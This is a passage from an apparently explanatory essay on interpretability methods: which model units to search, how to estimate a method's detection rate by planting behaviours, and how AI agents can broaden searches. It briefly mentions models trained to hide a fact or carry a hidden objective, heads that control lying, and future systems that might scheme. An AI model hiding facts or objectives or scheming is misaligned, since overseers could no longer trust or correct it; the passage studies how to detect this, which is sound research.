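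But investigators can study only incidents that somebody has noticed, and the shorter horizon makes it harder to justify tools that take years to develop. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, QK attributions and HeadVis, but they still don't know how to build an inventory of an attention layer. If they now work on attention only when an incident requires it, that inventory may take longer.

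Different organisations can make different choices. One reader of Gao's post was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches. Now that Anthropic has also moved towards nearer-term work, the field depends more on other groups to build tools that take longer to develop.

### Choosing the right unit

A researcher also has to decide what kind of unit to search for. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare the options using four criteria. A good unit is *sparse* if it involves little of the model, *general* if it explains many kinds of input, *selective* if it affects little besides the behaviour in question, and *faithful* if it reflects what the original model does. No unit is best on all four, so the choice depends on the goal:

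| Goal | Additional requirement | Suitable units | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour | People can understand the unit | Single directions, such as SAE features | The directions may not match what the model uses |
| Test a hypothesis | Changing the unit has the predicted effect | Subspaces with several dimensions, sometimes neurons | Training may create a variable that the model doesn't have |
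| Locate or edit a behaviour | The change works without side effects | Whole layers, MLP or attention outputs, sometimes neurons | The unit may affect other behaviours |

Software also influences which components researchers study. Mueller and colleagues point out that the popular library TransformerLens makes it easy to intervene on neurons, heads and layers, while another, pyvene, is designed for finding subspaces. They also recommend more work on features that a model represents nonlinearly, which researchers have rarely used as units in causal experiments.

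Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats and cars, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks the neuron detected a V shape they share. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture.

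If language models are similar, researchers could examine the model's own neurons without first training a dictionary. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons in language models rarely write two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, which gives Cammarata some support. But their results concern MLP neurons, so even if these are easy to read, researchers still need another way to explain where attention heads attend.

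### Searching more evenly

When researchers can list all the units of one kind, they can test every one and rank their effects. A fair comparison between kinds of unit needs the same prompts, similar effort in tuning each method, and units of comparable size. Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer has the same effect on the prediction as changing the prompt, so it would rank above any small group of heads without showing where the model computes the prediction.

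Equal effort doesn't mean an equal chance of success, because some tools are better than others. Researchers could measure the difference by planting behaviours in known places. For example, they could train a model to hide a fact while updating only a few chosen heads, and then ask another team to find those heads. If a method finds the right heads in 8 of 20 such models, $q$ is about 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.11. A failed search with that method should multiply the odds that the behaviour is in the heads by about 0.6.

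Most existing tests don't provide this number. In the audit of the model with a hidden objective, researchers knew what they had planted, but not which components carried it. The MIB benchmark includes one model with a known circuit, but the task is simple. Gao suggests confining a behaviour to one part of a model with gradient routing, a training method that controls which parts of a network learn from which data.

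Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured $q$ could be too high. DeepMind's team doesn't recommend exploring artificially trained models in the hope of finding something useful, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to real ones. A commenter replied that today's ordinary models may be just as misleading about future systems, which could be more aware of their situation and might scheme. Artificial models have an advantage for estimating $q$ because somebody knows the answer, and DeepMind's team accepts them for testing something narrow and specific.

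Researchers should also report where they did not look. A paper on deception should list the layers, components and token positions searched, and how often its method finds planted examples, so that readers can estimate what the search might have missed. If a paper reports only that 46 heads control lying, readers may assume that the researchers also checked the MLPs. Failed searches are worth publishing for the same reason.

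AI agents could make broad searches take much less effort. To find the neurons behind a planted behaviour, Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, and left the choice of neurons to a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. If agents made all three searches in the earlier example take the same effort, the order would depend only on $pq$, and attention would come first with 0.20, followed by the residual stream with 0.18 and the MLPs with 0.15.

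A broad search also produces more false leads. If 1 per cent of irrelevant heads pass a test by chance, a search of 1,024 heads will turn up about ten of them, so the agent has to confirm its findings on new prompts. Automating the search also doesn't remove the limits of the tools used. A discussion of *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both DeepMind and Gao, proposes training specialised AI assistants for interpretability. If their developers train them only on residual-stream activations, the assistants will search the most popular site faster but still miss whatever shows up only in attention patterns.
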